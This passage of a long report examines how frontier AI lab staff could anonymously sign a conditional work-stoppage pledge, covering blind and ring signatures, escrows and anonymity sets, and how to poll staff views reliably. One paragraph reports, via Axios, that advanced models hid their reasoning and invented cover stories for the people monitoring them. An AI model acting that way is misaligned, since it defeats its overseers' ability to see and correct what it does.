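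The organisers could compromise by publishing nothing until each lab had, say, half the signers it needed. By then the figures would be more likely to encourage people than to put them off, and the signers would still get some warning before they had to stop. The organisers would have to gather the first half through private conversations, much as the organisers of Pacing the Frontier collected most of their signatures before the letter came out.

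## Can a platform prove that someone works at a lab without exposing them?

Outsiders will take a pledge seriously only if they believe the signers are real employees and nobody has signed twice. Publishing the names would settle both points, but signers need to hide their names, especially from their employers, until enough colleagues have joined. Knopf (2019) describes the same choice for whistleblowers, who risk retribution if they act in public and disbelief if they act anonymously.

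Verified anonymity is meant to avoid that choice by proving that a participant works at a given company without publishing who they are. Existing software can do this fairly well. Much of the remaining danger comes from things software can't fix, such as a team of only four people.

### How the letters checked their signers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful models. Commenters on *FLI open letter* soon pointed out false signatures, including one for Xi Jinping that misspelled his country's name and one for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. The institute now checks signers' email addresses, filters out duplicates and has someone review each signature before publication, which works well for people who want their names to be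 public.

The organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided*, the letter by Google and OpenAI staff about military AI, confirmed each signer's work email address or reviewed other proof of employment. Only one organiser could see who the anonymous signers were, and the organisers deleted those signers' details within 24 hours. They admitted that after the deletion they could not rule out duplicate signatures.

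That was probably a sensible trade-off. A few duplicates would not have changed what a letter with hundreds of signatures meant, whereas people could have lost their jobs if the list had leaked. But the organisers of a conditional pledge can't delete the names, because they have to publish them later.

Verifying a work email address also leaves a trace with the employer, because the message passes through the employer's mail system. The Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* page warns academics who want to sign that institutional filters "sometimes hold automated mail". A filter that can hold a message can also record who received it. A signer who shows an organiser her payslip or staff badge avoids the mail system, but the organiser then knows her name.

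It is less clear how the organisers of Pacing the Frontier checked employment. They knew some signers' identities, because Roon gave them his real name and they chose to print his pseudonym. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. If the non-profits' staff handled the list, signers were trusting them too.

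Outside groups can face legal pressure to disclose information they hold. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with former OpenAI employees, among others. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. A lab's lawyers could ask for a list of signers in the same way, though this dispute was unrelated to Pacing the Frontier, which came a year later.

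The letter also gives some idea of who wants anonymity. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, roughly a third of the Google signers are anonymous, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic and under a fifth at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter as companies, so their staff had less to fear from signing openly. Meta doesn't fit this explanation, because under a fifth of its signers withheld their names even though its chief executive was complaining about his rivals' "doom" that same day.

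### What Blind knows about its users

Many technology workers already use Blind, an app that verifies where people work and lets them discuss their employers anonymously. A new user enters a work email address and types in the code sent to it. Her posts then appear under a username and the name of her company.

Blind says that it keeps the email check separate from user accounts and stores each work address only as a hash, a string of characters that a formula produces from the address. Nobody can run the formula backwards, but work addresses are easy to guess because most companies build them from people's names. Someone who obtained the hashes and knew the formula, including any secret value it uses, could apply it to every address at a company with 10,000 employees and look for matches in well under a second on a laptop.

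In December 2018 TechCrunch reported that Blind had left a server online without a password. It held records about people who had signed up or logged in since the start of November, including private messages and, in some cases, readable work email addresses. Blind blamed an error made while developing an internal tool. Its main system may have worked as it claimed, but its engineers had copied data to a server without the same protections.

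Legal demands for Blind's data have had mixed results. In 2021 someone who appeared to work for South Korea's public housing corporation used Blind to mock people angry about its land speculation scandal. Police searched Blind's Seoul office but closed the case without finding the author. In 2023 a user whose account marked him as a police officer threatened a knife attack at a Seoul railway station, and police arrested him within a day. He was not an officer, so Blind's verification had also failed. According to prosecutors, he had created about 100 Blind accounts with fake work addresses at various employers and sold them.

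### Signing something you cannot see

The oldest relevant cryptographic tool is the blind signature (unrelated to the app Blind), which David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. Chaum compared it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. An employee writes a random number on a slip, puts it in the envelope, and shows a checker proof of her employment. The checker signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. She can later take out the slip and use it to sign a pledge or answer a poll. The checker recognises the signature but can't tell which employee the slip came from.

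In practice, arithmetic replaces the carbon paper. Suppose the checker's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. (Real keys are hundreds of digits long.) The employee's random number is 5. She picks a second secret number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40. Dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 7, and she sends this 7 to the checker. The checker raises it to the power of the private key, again keeps the remainder, and returns 28. She divides that by her secret 2 to get 14.

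The checker would also have got 14 by signing her number, 5, directly. Anyone can confirm the signature with the public key, because 14³ divided by 33 leaves 5. But the checker has seen only 7 and 28. In general, for a number m, a secret r, a public key (n, e) and a private key d, (m × rᵉ)ᵈ leaves the same remainder as mᵈ × r when divided by n. The employee then divides out r, leaving the signature mᵈ.

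If the checker gives each employee only one slip, nobody can sign twice. Cloudflare already uses a similar method, Privacy Pass, so that people don't have to keep proving they aren't bots. *Anonymous credentials* calls Privacy Pass the most widely deployed anonymous credential standard in the world.

The weakness is that the checker knows who asked for a slip. The employer can't be the checker because, as Varshney, Agrawal and Jhanwar point out in *YouChoose*, merely asking an employer for an anonymous credential would make it suspicious. An outside checker would still hold a list of people interested enough to ask. The list would reveal less if most people wanted their slips for something routine, such as access to a forum about pay, and later used the same slips to sign a pledge.

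### Hiding among colleagues

In a group signature scheme, any member can sign for the group, but an appointed manager can find out who signed. That rules it out for a pledge unless everyone trusts the manager. A ring signature scheme has no manager. The signer combines other people's public keys with her own private key, and anyone can then verify that one of the key holders signed, but not which one.

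The other members of the ring don't have to agree to be included, or even know about it. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* presents this as the main advantage, since one employee could sign a statement on behalf of a ring of a thousand colleagues without talking to any of them. The post also acknowledges the drawback that people can find their names attached to a message they disagree with.

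The practical obstacle is that the colleagues need published keys that outsiders can connect to real people. Varshney et al. note that this normally takes the organisation's cooperation. Another programmer's tool, Nostringer, makes ring signatures from accounts on Nostr, a decentralised social network whose users hold their own keys. The post's author used AI to build a web app on top of it, but doesn't expect many Anthropic and OpenAI employees to join Nostr. Nostringer also hasn't had a security audit. A commenter suggested using keys from Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Only someone with many of the company's employees in their contacts, such as a journalist, could check these signatures.

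An ordinary ring signature doesn't stop one person from signing more than once. In a linkable ring signature, the software also calculates a tag from the signer's private key and the name of the pledge. If she signs the same pledge again, the tag is the same, so the duplicate is obvious. Nobody can calculate her tag without her private key. This would have let the organisers of *We Will Not Be Divided* detect duplicates after deleting their records, if their signers had all had suitable keys.

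### Using an account the employee already has

Most lab employees don't have a published key, but all of them have a work account. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can show that someone controls one of these accounts without showing which one.

On StealthNote, a message board for employees, a user signs in with her work account through Google, which issues a digitally signed token containing her name and email address. According to Aztec's *StealthNote*, the app adds a hash of her message before Google signs the token, which ties the message to her account. Publishing the token would reveal who she is, so her software instead produces a proof that it holds a token with a valid Google signature, an address at her company's domain and a hash matching her message. The board then displays the message with the company's name.

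This method requires the employer to use Google Workspace, the business version of Google's email and office software. It is also a poor choice for Google DeepMind employees, because Google would issue the token and know which employee requested it. Google could also hash each message on the board and look for the matching request, unless the app mixed a random number into the message before hashing it. At other companies, the people who manage work accounts may be able to see which outside services an employee has signed in to.

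*Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* raises a different concern, which is that Aztec could remove StealthNote messages it didn't like. Aztec is the company behind the programming language StealthNote uses, and it verifies the messages and hosts the site. Removing messages would matter more for a pledge than for a discussion board, because a missing signature could keep the total below the number that triggers the pledge.

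Varshney and colleagues' method, YouChoose, doesn't need Google. The employee sends email from her work account through a verifier, who relays the encrypted traffic to the company's mail server without being able to read it. In the simplest version, she sends two messages to another account of her own. The verifier tosses a coin to decide which one to let through, and she tells the verifier which one arrived. Someone without a work account would have to guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right once but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Another version gives the same assurance with a single email and adds only about a second to the sending time.

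The exchange looks like ordinary email to the mail server. But the method assumes that the employer can't see the traffic between the employee and the verifier, and can't recognise the verifier's internet address. The first assumption fails if the employee uses a company laptop or the office network, and many companies allow access to work email only from devices they manage.

ASML, the Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard University, has built other tools for Psst, an organisation that helps technology workers report wrongdoing. One gives the employee a unique code disguised as a shopping list, which she emails from her work account. Company mail servers routinely add a digital signature to outgoing messages, so Psst can check that the email is genuine. The employer would see only an employee emailing somebody about groceries, unless it knew which address to look for. But the email includes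 her own address, so she has to trust whoever receives it.

Another of the lab's tools checks that a connection comes from the company's network while hiding where the data is going. It can't distinguish between employees, so it can't be used to count signers.

ASML's most promising tool for lab staff uses LinkedIn, where members can confirm a work email address and show this on their profile. A browser extension certifies that the user's LinkedIn account lists a verified address at the company, without collecting her name. If she confirmed the address two years ago for career reasons, the certification leaves no new trace for her employer to find. But she may have left the company since then. ASML describes its email methods as showing "current or former" ownership of an address.

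All of these tools leave some risk of exposure, but much less than a list of names on an organiser's laptop would.

### Keeping names until enough people have signed

A pledge that publishes signers' names once a set condition is met has to store those names until then, whereas a poll can end without ever identifying its participants. The closest existing systems are for people reporting sexual misconduct, who often fear being the first to accuse someone.

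The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the theory of information escrows in 2012. A victim deposits an allegation with a neutral third party, who keeps it sealed and forwards it only if a set number of other people accuse the same person, so nobody has to go first. An escrow might also delay some reports, because a victim who would otherwise have reported the matter immediately may deposit the allegation and wait.

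Callisto, an American non-profit, began offering such a service to university students in 2015. At first, users had to trust Callisto with everything they deposited. In 2018 a team including the cryptographer Dan Boneh published a redesign that required much less trust. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key to a sealed record is 7, and Callisto hides it in the line y = 7 + 3x. One accuser deposits the point (1, 10) and another the point (2, 13). Any number of lines pass through a single point, so one deposit gives no information about the key. Anyone with both points can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. Callisto uses a different line for each perpetrator, so two accusers' points reveal the key only if they named the same person. A match lets a counsellor read both records and contact the victims privately.

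A pledge that needed 50 signers could replace the line with a curve that takes 50 points to determine. Such a pledge would be simpler than Callisto in one way, because the organisers would already know that all the signers were agreeing to the same thing. But Callisto's users talk privately after a match and can still decide what to do, whereas a delay pledge would publish everyone's name at once.

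Later designs spread trust more widely. WhoToo (2019) divides the work among several servers and is meant to stop one person from reaching the threshold by filing several accusations. In a secure allegation escrow (2020), each person can set her own threshold, and the contents stay secret as long as most of the organisations running the servers are honest. Personal thresholds would suit a platform that looks for the largest group willing to act, and the escrow would prevent any single organisation from holding the full list of who would stop work and under what conditions.

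Psst's system is the closest to something lab staff could use. Turk (2025), in *Shared Secrets*, calls it a "digital safe" for technology whistleblowers. As ASML's *Selfhood in the Shadows* explains, the safe verifies that a report comes from an insider, then keeps it encrypted until enough other reports arrive about the same company and subject. ASML's prototype splits each encrypted report among independent servers, which release the fragments to the recipient only when there are enough matching reports. A pledge could use this design to store signers' names instead of reports. ASML has also used protected areas of computer chips to let users check which program a server is running, although security researchers have broken such protections several times.

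Organisers could do without an escrow by having signers withhold their names until the total reached the trigger. Each person would sign anonymously, then come forward and prove that one of the signatures was theirs. There would be no list of names to leak. But somebody would have to come forward first, and the others could stay silent and lose nothing, which is the problem the pledge is meant to solve.

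### When the crowd is too small

Even perfect cryptography only hides a signer within the group of people who could have produced her signature, which is called her anonymity set. The following invented numbers show how quickly that set can shrink at a lab with 5,000 employees.

| What people know about the anonymous signer | How many employees it could be |
|---|---|
| She works at the lab | 5,000 |
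| She works on pretraining | 80 |
| Her job title is research engineer | 15 |
| She is based in London | 4 |
| Two of those four have already signed under their own names | 2 |

Each detail about an anonymous signer's job makes her signature more persuasive to outsiders, who want to know whether the people training the models are worried, but it also makes her easier to identify. If the details fit only two employees, her manager may well know which of them has complained about safety. Colleagues who signed openly have unintentionally made this easier, because he can rule them out.

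Pacing the Frontier identifies anonymous signers only by employer. This protects the signers at Anthropic well, because it hides about 130 of them among more than 5,000 people. But the list also includes one anonymous signer at each of Mistral, Imbue and humans&. Imbue and humans& are small start-ups, where a founder trying to identify the signer might have only a few dozen people to consider. The organisers could have listed all three signers under "other companies" without losing much information.

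Vague job titles help keep signers anonymous. A large share of the named signers at OpenAI and Anthropic call themselves "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean almost any engineer or researcher. A platform could refuse to display any detail shared by fewer than, say, 100 employees. That would prevent it from displaying most team names, including those of the teams whose signatures would best show how much a stoppage would slow a lab down.

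### Timing, style and company laptops

A tally that changes in real time can reveal who signed. If a researcher tells her manager at lunch that she has heard about a pledge, and her lab's total rises from 27 to 28 that afternoon, he may suspect her. The evidence is stronger when someone leaves. If signers revoke their pledge on leaving the lab, as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* recommends, and the total drops by one in a week when only one person resigns, colleagues can infer that she had signed. The platform could update its totals once a month and round them down to the nearest ten, though signers would then have less warning that the trigger was close.

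Writing style can identify people too. In 2012, a team including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan matched anonymous blog posts to the right author among 100,000 candidates about a fifth of the time. A lab would have far fewer candidates, years of internal messages from each of them, and some of the best language software. The simplest defence is for the platform not to allow free text. If it does allow comments, signers could have a language model rewrite theirs, preferably one their employer doesn't run.

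Companies can record which sites an employee visits on a work laptop, and sometimes what is on her screen. Using a personal phone away from the office avoids this, but verification often requires her work account, where her employer could still find a trace. An organiser might therefore ask people to verify themselves some weeks before they sign anything, so that the trace has no obvious connection with the pledge.

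### Fake signers

All the methods that rely on a work account are flawed because the employer controls the accounts. A company can create as many email addresses on its own domain as it likes. Mail from these addresses carries genuine signatures, and the addresses would pass both StealthNote's and YouChoose's checks. Cryptography can prove that a signature came from a company account, but not that a worried engineer was using it.

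Fake signers on a letter are mainly an embarrassment, but in a pledge with an escrow they can do the same damage as Cashman's infiltrators, without anyone having to recruit loyal employees. If a lab's trigger is 50 signatures and 30 employees have signed, someone with 20 fake accounts could set it off, and the system would publish the 30 real names as designed. If the pledge needed 50 signers at each of several labs, the attacker would have to reach the trigger at each one, which is an argument for that otherwise awkward condition.

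It would be risky for a company because the fake names would also appear in public, and there is no sign that any lab has tried it. Outsiders might be less cautious. The Korean who sold Blind accounts shows that there can be a market for fake employee accounts, and a prankster or a foreign intelligence service could also want to see the list.

Someone who knew the company could remove suspicious names before publication, but she would then be another person who had seen the whole list. The organisers could also ask each new signer to have two existing signers vouch for her, which an employer would find much harder to fake than an email address. But each signer would then know a few of the others, so one infiltrator who won people's trust could report several colleagues.

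Contractors and interns often have company email addresses too. Organisers would need to decide in advance whether to count them, because a lab that wanted to discredit the total would raise the question afterwards.

### Who has to be trusted

Splitting an escrow among several servers helps only if the people who run them are independent of one another. Five servers run by one non-profit are a single target for a hacker or a court order. A university, a union and a digital rights group in different countries would be harder to compromise together, and most lab employees would probably trust at least one of them. Someone would still have to write the software and check that the servers were running it.

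The table compares the designs, assuming that the software has no serious flaws.

| Design | Whom the signer must trust | With what | What outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organiser checks proof of employment, as for *We Will Not Be Divided* | That organiser | Her name, until deletion | That nobody signed twice |
| Blind | The company that runs the app | Her work address and its separation from her posts | That each account belongs to a real employee |
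| Blind signatures | Whoever checks employment and issues the slips | The fact that she asked for one | That the checker gave one slip each, and only to employees |
| Linkable ring signatures | Nobody, apart from the authors of the software | Nothing, if she protects her private key | That the keys belong to employees |
| StealthNote | Google and the site's operator | A record that she signed in; fair display of her message | That the employer has not created fake accounts |
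| YouChoose | The verifier | Her internet address, but not her email address | That the verifier is honest and the accounts are real |
| An escrow with one operator | The operator | Her name, until the trigger | That the operator counts correctly |
| An escrow split among several servers | Enough of the operators to prevent the rest from opening it | Fragments of her name, which are useless separately | That fake signers did not set off the trigger |

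## What do lab employees think, and how could a poll find out?

The tools that let staff sign a pledge anonymously would also let them answer a poll anonymously. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a poll showing what share of any frontier lab's employees want slower development. Researchers have surveyed other people in the field, labs have surveyed their own staff about other subjects, and journalists have reported what people inside the companies say to one another.

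### Surveys of the wider field

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers three times since 2016. It contacted about 20,000 people for the third poll, published in January 2024, and 2,778 answered. Half of those who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 percent or more.

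Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that can outperform a human at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers see extinction as a concern, and that at least one survey should cover it.

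Grace is right that somebody should ask, but her results show how much wording matters. On average, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, though the two events sound almost the same. Wording could easily skew a poll of lab staff in the same way.

Only about 14 percent of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey took part. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her, and she suspects that those who reply are more junior or keener to be heard. The survey went to published researchers, most of whom don't work at a frontier lab. Respondents disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

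For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts in spring 2023 to rate 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 51 who answered, 25 worked at labs. The lab staff gave an average score of 1.4 to the statement that a lab should pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities, and the other respondents gave it 1.9. With so few respondents, that gap could be chance. Across all 50 statements, lab staff were more supportive than academics or people from non-profits.

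This result doesn't show that lab employees in general support a pause. Schuett and colleagues picked people for their expertise in safety and governance, so the 25 are a poor guide to the views of engineers who train models. The statement also didn't specify which capabilities would count or how long the pause would last, and the researchers suspected that this abstract wording had increased agreement.

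A more recent survey is less relevant than it looks. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported on a study by a firm called Movchan Agency, in which 82 percent of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 72 percent said they would support pausing work on AI capability. "AI workers" could mean almost anyone in the industry. The question about silence also combined safety, capability and accuracy, so the 82 percent would include an employee who kept quiet about a chatbot getting dates wrong because it felt risky to mention.

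An organizer could poll lab staff on Blind, an app that verifies where its users work and where they already post polls. No Blind poll of lab employees about catastrophic risk seems to be public. Such a poll would reach only the employees who use the app and happen to see the question, and nobody outside Blind would know how many saw it without answering.

### What labs ask their own staff

Labs survey their employees too, though usually about their work. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Staff said they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 60 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive because of it.

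Anthropic has also used staff opinion to judge how dangerous its models are. It asks a few employees whether a new model could replace an entry-level researcher, because such a model might speed up AI development. In 2025, none of seven researchers thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 could completely automate a junior researcher's work. In April 2026, one of 18 thought Claude Mythos Preview was already a "drop-in replacement", according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, which quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

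If Anthropic had picked those 18 people at random, the share of all its researchers who agreed could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 27 percent. A company can learn of a problem from a survey this small, but can hardly rule one out.

Anthropic has nevertheless used one for that purpose. In February 2026, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that argument in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR writes that Anthropic's models had outgrown most of the company's tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found that one of the 16 had never directly answered a question about how soon the model might reach the entry-level standard, and expected Anthropic to make this clear. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reacted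 to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes", though he thought every other lab's system was worse.

These employees were judging a product their company wanted to release. If enough of them had said it could replace a junior colleague, Anthropic would have found it harder to call the risk very low. They may all have answered honestly, but a poll on slowing development would put staff under even more pressure to give the answer that suits their company.

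### What "many employees" means

The strongest recent claim about opinion inside the labs comes from *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills 2026), an Axios article from November 24, 2026. It reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. The article cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

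Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if that hurt the company.

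Two dozen sources are enough to show that this debate is happening and what it is about, but not how many employees take each side. The two companies have about 16,000 employees, by the LinkedIn headcounts Mowshowitz reproduced, so 25 sources would be about 0.16 percent of them even if every source worked there. People who talk to a reporter are also unlikely to be typical, because an employee who thinks the models are fine has little reason to risk her job by calling Axios.

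The New York Times report that The Irish Times published in September has the same limitation. It drew on a dozen employees at several companies, nine of whom described staff gathering after the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do. "Many agreed that AI was being built too rapidly", the newspaper wrote. "Many" could mean most of the people at those meetings, but they were presumably more worried than the staff who didn't attend.

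Signatures have a different flaw, since people can only sign in favour. The nine tenths of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign Pacing the Frontier may include people who wanted something much stronger.

Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned, he said AI's own developers think it might "kill us all" before the decade is out. A poll could test this claim, since it is about what a group of people believe. The public's opinion is much easier to find. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent of the more than 1,300 likely American voters polled that same week supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. For opinion inside the labs, the article had only statements by individuals, including a former Google DeepMind researcher who said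 that "many researchers" believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The closest thing to an independent poll of lab staff is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for legal protection for AI employees. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part.

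The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI asks what concerns employees are aware of, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels staff can use to disclose them. The answers could show why worried employees stay silent, but not how many employees want to slow development, because the questions are about whistleblowing. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for, so AIWI may not be able to produce reliable results for individual labs. AIWI also says it doesn't want to compare companies.

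AIWI promises not to record IP addresses or use cookies, and it stores any contact details separately from the answers. It advises people to use a personal device on a private network, and provides a QR code to scan if they opened the page at work.

AIWI checks respondents without asking for a work email address or a badge. It says its recruitment methods, or "verified entry points", give it a first indication of where people work, perhaps because it sends links through contacts at particular companies. The survey also includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer. Afterwards, AIWI looks for contradictory answers and removes those that suggest bad faith. These checks would probably catch bots and casual outsiders, but would be less likely to catch a recent former employee or a current one who filled in the survey twice.

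AIWI also says that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" and odd patterns of navigation, but at the top of the same page it promises "no metadata collection". Perhaps it means that it collects nothing that identifies a person and records only how long people spend on each question. That would be harmless in most cases. But if the records include the time of day, someone who obtained them could compare them with a company's network logs to find out who had the survey open. AIWI could resolve the contradiction by listing exactly what it records and when it deletes those records.

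AIWI suggests that people who want to book an interview hide their email address by adding "+survey" to the username. This doesn't work, because anyone can delete the suffix to get the original address. Apple's Hide My Email, which AIWI also recommends, does work because it creates a random address.

AIWI also has a stake in the results. It has lobbied AI companies publicly and privately to strengthen their whistleblowing policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies*, which calls on companies to publish those policies, lists Coventry academic Dimitrios Kafteranis as a supporter. A finding that staff are afraid to speak would help this campaign. The finding could still be true, but outsiders would need to see the full questionnaire and the number of responses to judge it. AIWI says it will publish a report, but none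 seems to have appeared yet.

### When most people don't answer

The number of responses matters because it is hard to tell what the people who don't answer think. Suppose 500 of a lab's 5,000 employees answer a poll, and 300 of them, or 60 percent, favour a delay. Those 300 are only 6 percent of the staff, but a newspaper might report that most staff want to slow down. The true share could be anywhere from 6 percent, if all 4,500 people who didn't answer oppose a delay, to 96 percent, if they all favour one.

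If a share r of the staff answers and a share s of those says yes, the share of all staff who would say yes lies between r × s and r × s + (1 − r). Throughout the table, s is 60 percent.

| Share of staff who answer | Lowest possible support among all staff | Highest possible support |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 96% |
| 30% | 18% | 88% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 70% | 42% | 72% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

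At 60 percent support, the poll would prove that a majority of staff favoured a delay only if more than 83 percent answered.

The truth is very unlikely to be at either end of these ranges, but it is hard to say where in between, because missing answers could bias the result in either direction. Worried employees have more reason to fill in a survey about danger, which would make support look too high, but they may also be more afraid of exposure, which would make it look too low. Pollsters often correct for groups that are underrepresented, such as engineers, by giving more weight to the members who did answer. This doesn't help if the engineers who answered think differently from those who didn't.

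A pollster would do better to choose fewer people and press harder for their answers. If a pollster picked 400 of the 5,000 employees at random, persuaded 320 to answer, and found 60 percent of those in support, support among all employees would be between 48 and 68 percent, give or take about five points for chance. That range is far narrower than the one from 500 volunteers, even though fewer people answered. But a random sample requires a complete staff list, which only the company has.

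Even a poll of volunteers needs a reliable staff count, or nobody can calculate the response rate. The pollster should fix the date of the count and decide beforehand whether to include contractors. The opinions of the people who train models matter most to anyone planning a stoppage, so the pollster should count those people separately from the sales staff.

### Asking what people would do

Two people who give the same probability of catastrophe can want different things, so a poll also has to ask what they would do about it. The arguments Axios reported suggest some questions. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release could want to keep it inside the company or to stop training its successor. Only the second would slow development, so the poll should ask about each separately. It should also ask whether employees would want their lab to stop alone or only if its rivals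 did too.

The most useful poll question for a conditional pledge is how many colleagues would have to stop work before the respondent would too. The answers would give organisers the distribution of thresholds in Granovetter's model, without a list of names. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers. Twenty would stop alone, 60 would stop if at least 50 others did, 120 if at least 150 others did, and 300 if at least 400 others did. The remaining 500 wouldn't stop at all. Without coordination, only the first 20 would stop, because the next group needs 50. A pledge could let 500 stop together, because each would have 499 others.

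However, this estimate is sensitive to polling errors. If the last group contained 180 people instead of 300, the total would be 380, too few for those who need 400 others. They would all drop out, and the largest workable group would be 200. A polling error of 12 percentage points could therefore lead organisers to expect a stoppage two and a half times as large as the one they could get.

It is also worth asking employees what percentage of their colleagues they think would stop, since a poll that asked only for their own views could not show whether they misjudge one another. If 40 percent say they would stop and the average guess is 10 percent, employees greatly underestimate how many of their colleagues would stop.

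The AI Impacts results are a reason to test the wording by giving two versions of a question to random halves of the sample. A large difference would be a warning not to rely on either figure. The pollster should also publish the questions and the planned analysis in advance, as Schuett and colleagues did, so that nobody can accuse her of picking the most dramatic results.

### Hiding individual answers

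Some people will not admit to anyone that they would stop work, however good the software is. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, lets them answer without admitting it.

Each employee privately tosses two coins before answering whether she would stop work if 200 colleagues did. If both land heads, she gives the opposite of her true answer. Otherwise she tells the truth. Nobody who sees a "yes" can know whether she meant it, but the pollster knows that about a quarter of employees reversed their answers and can correct the total.

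If p is the probability that a respondent tells the truth, here 0.75, and y is the share who answer "yes", the estimated share who would stop is (y + p − 1) / (2p − 1). Suppose 400 people answer and 45 percent say "yes". The estimate is (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / (2 × 0.75 − 1), which is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40 percent. If 40 percent would stop, three quarters of them say "yes", which is 30 percent of all respondents. A quarter of the 60 percent who wouldn't stop also say "yes", which adds 15 percent and gives the original 45 percent.

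This method is less precise than asking directly. Its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move the result, is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a direct question. The pollster could be reasonably confident only that the true figure was between 30 and 50 percent. She would need about 1,650 respondents to match the precision of 400 direct answers, so the method would be almost useless at a small lab or for a single team.

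The protection is also only partial. In this example, two thirds of the people who said "yes" would in fact stop, so a leaked "yes" would give a manager reason for suspicion but not proof. The method also requires people to follow the instructions. If one in ten respondents, worried or not, distrusted it and said "no" whatever the coins showed, the estimate would fall from 40 to 31 percent.

Published totals can expose people too, even if no individual answer leaks. A pollster might refuse to publish results for any group with fewer than 20 respondents, but readers can sometimes work out the missing figures by subtraction. If 80 of 200 respondents at a lab would stop, and the published figures for every team but one add up to 70 of 185, then 10 of the 15 respondents on the remaining team would stop. To prevent this, the pollster has to withhold a second team's figures. A minimum group size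 also doesn't protect people in a unanimous group. If all 30 people on a team say they would stop, their manager knows what each of them said.

The same rules apply to whole companies. A poll with 600 respondents at Anthropic and six at xAI should report Anthropic separately and combine xAI's results with those of other labs. Organisers would lose separate results for one of the labs whose staff they know least about, but six answers wouldn't tell them much.

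### What publishing the results would do

If staff underestimate how many of their colleagues would stop, publishing the true figure could change what they do. The best evidence that such corrections work comes from an experiment in Saudi Arabia. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the real figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from about 23 percent to 32 percent. The effect might be smaller for lab staff, who could lose their jobs, while the men in the experiment risked only some embarrassment.

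John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment published with the letter Pacing the Frontier that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. A poll could create common knowledge about the views of staff who didn't sign, but only if the results were published rather than shown only to the board.

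Managers may be mistaken about their staff too. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary firms, in which 90 percent of executives thought that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The article suggests that many of those executives were wrong. An executive who believed that only a handful of activists wanted to slow down might respond differently if a poll found that a third of the research staff did.

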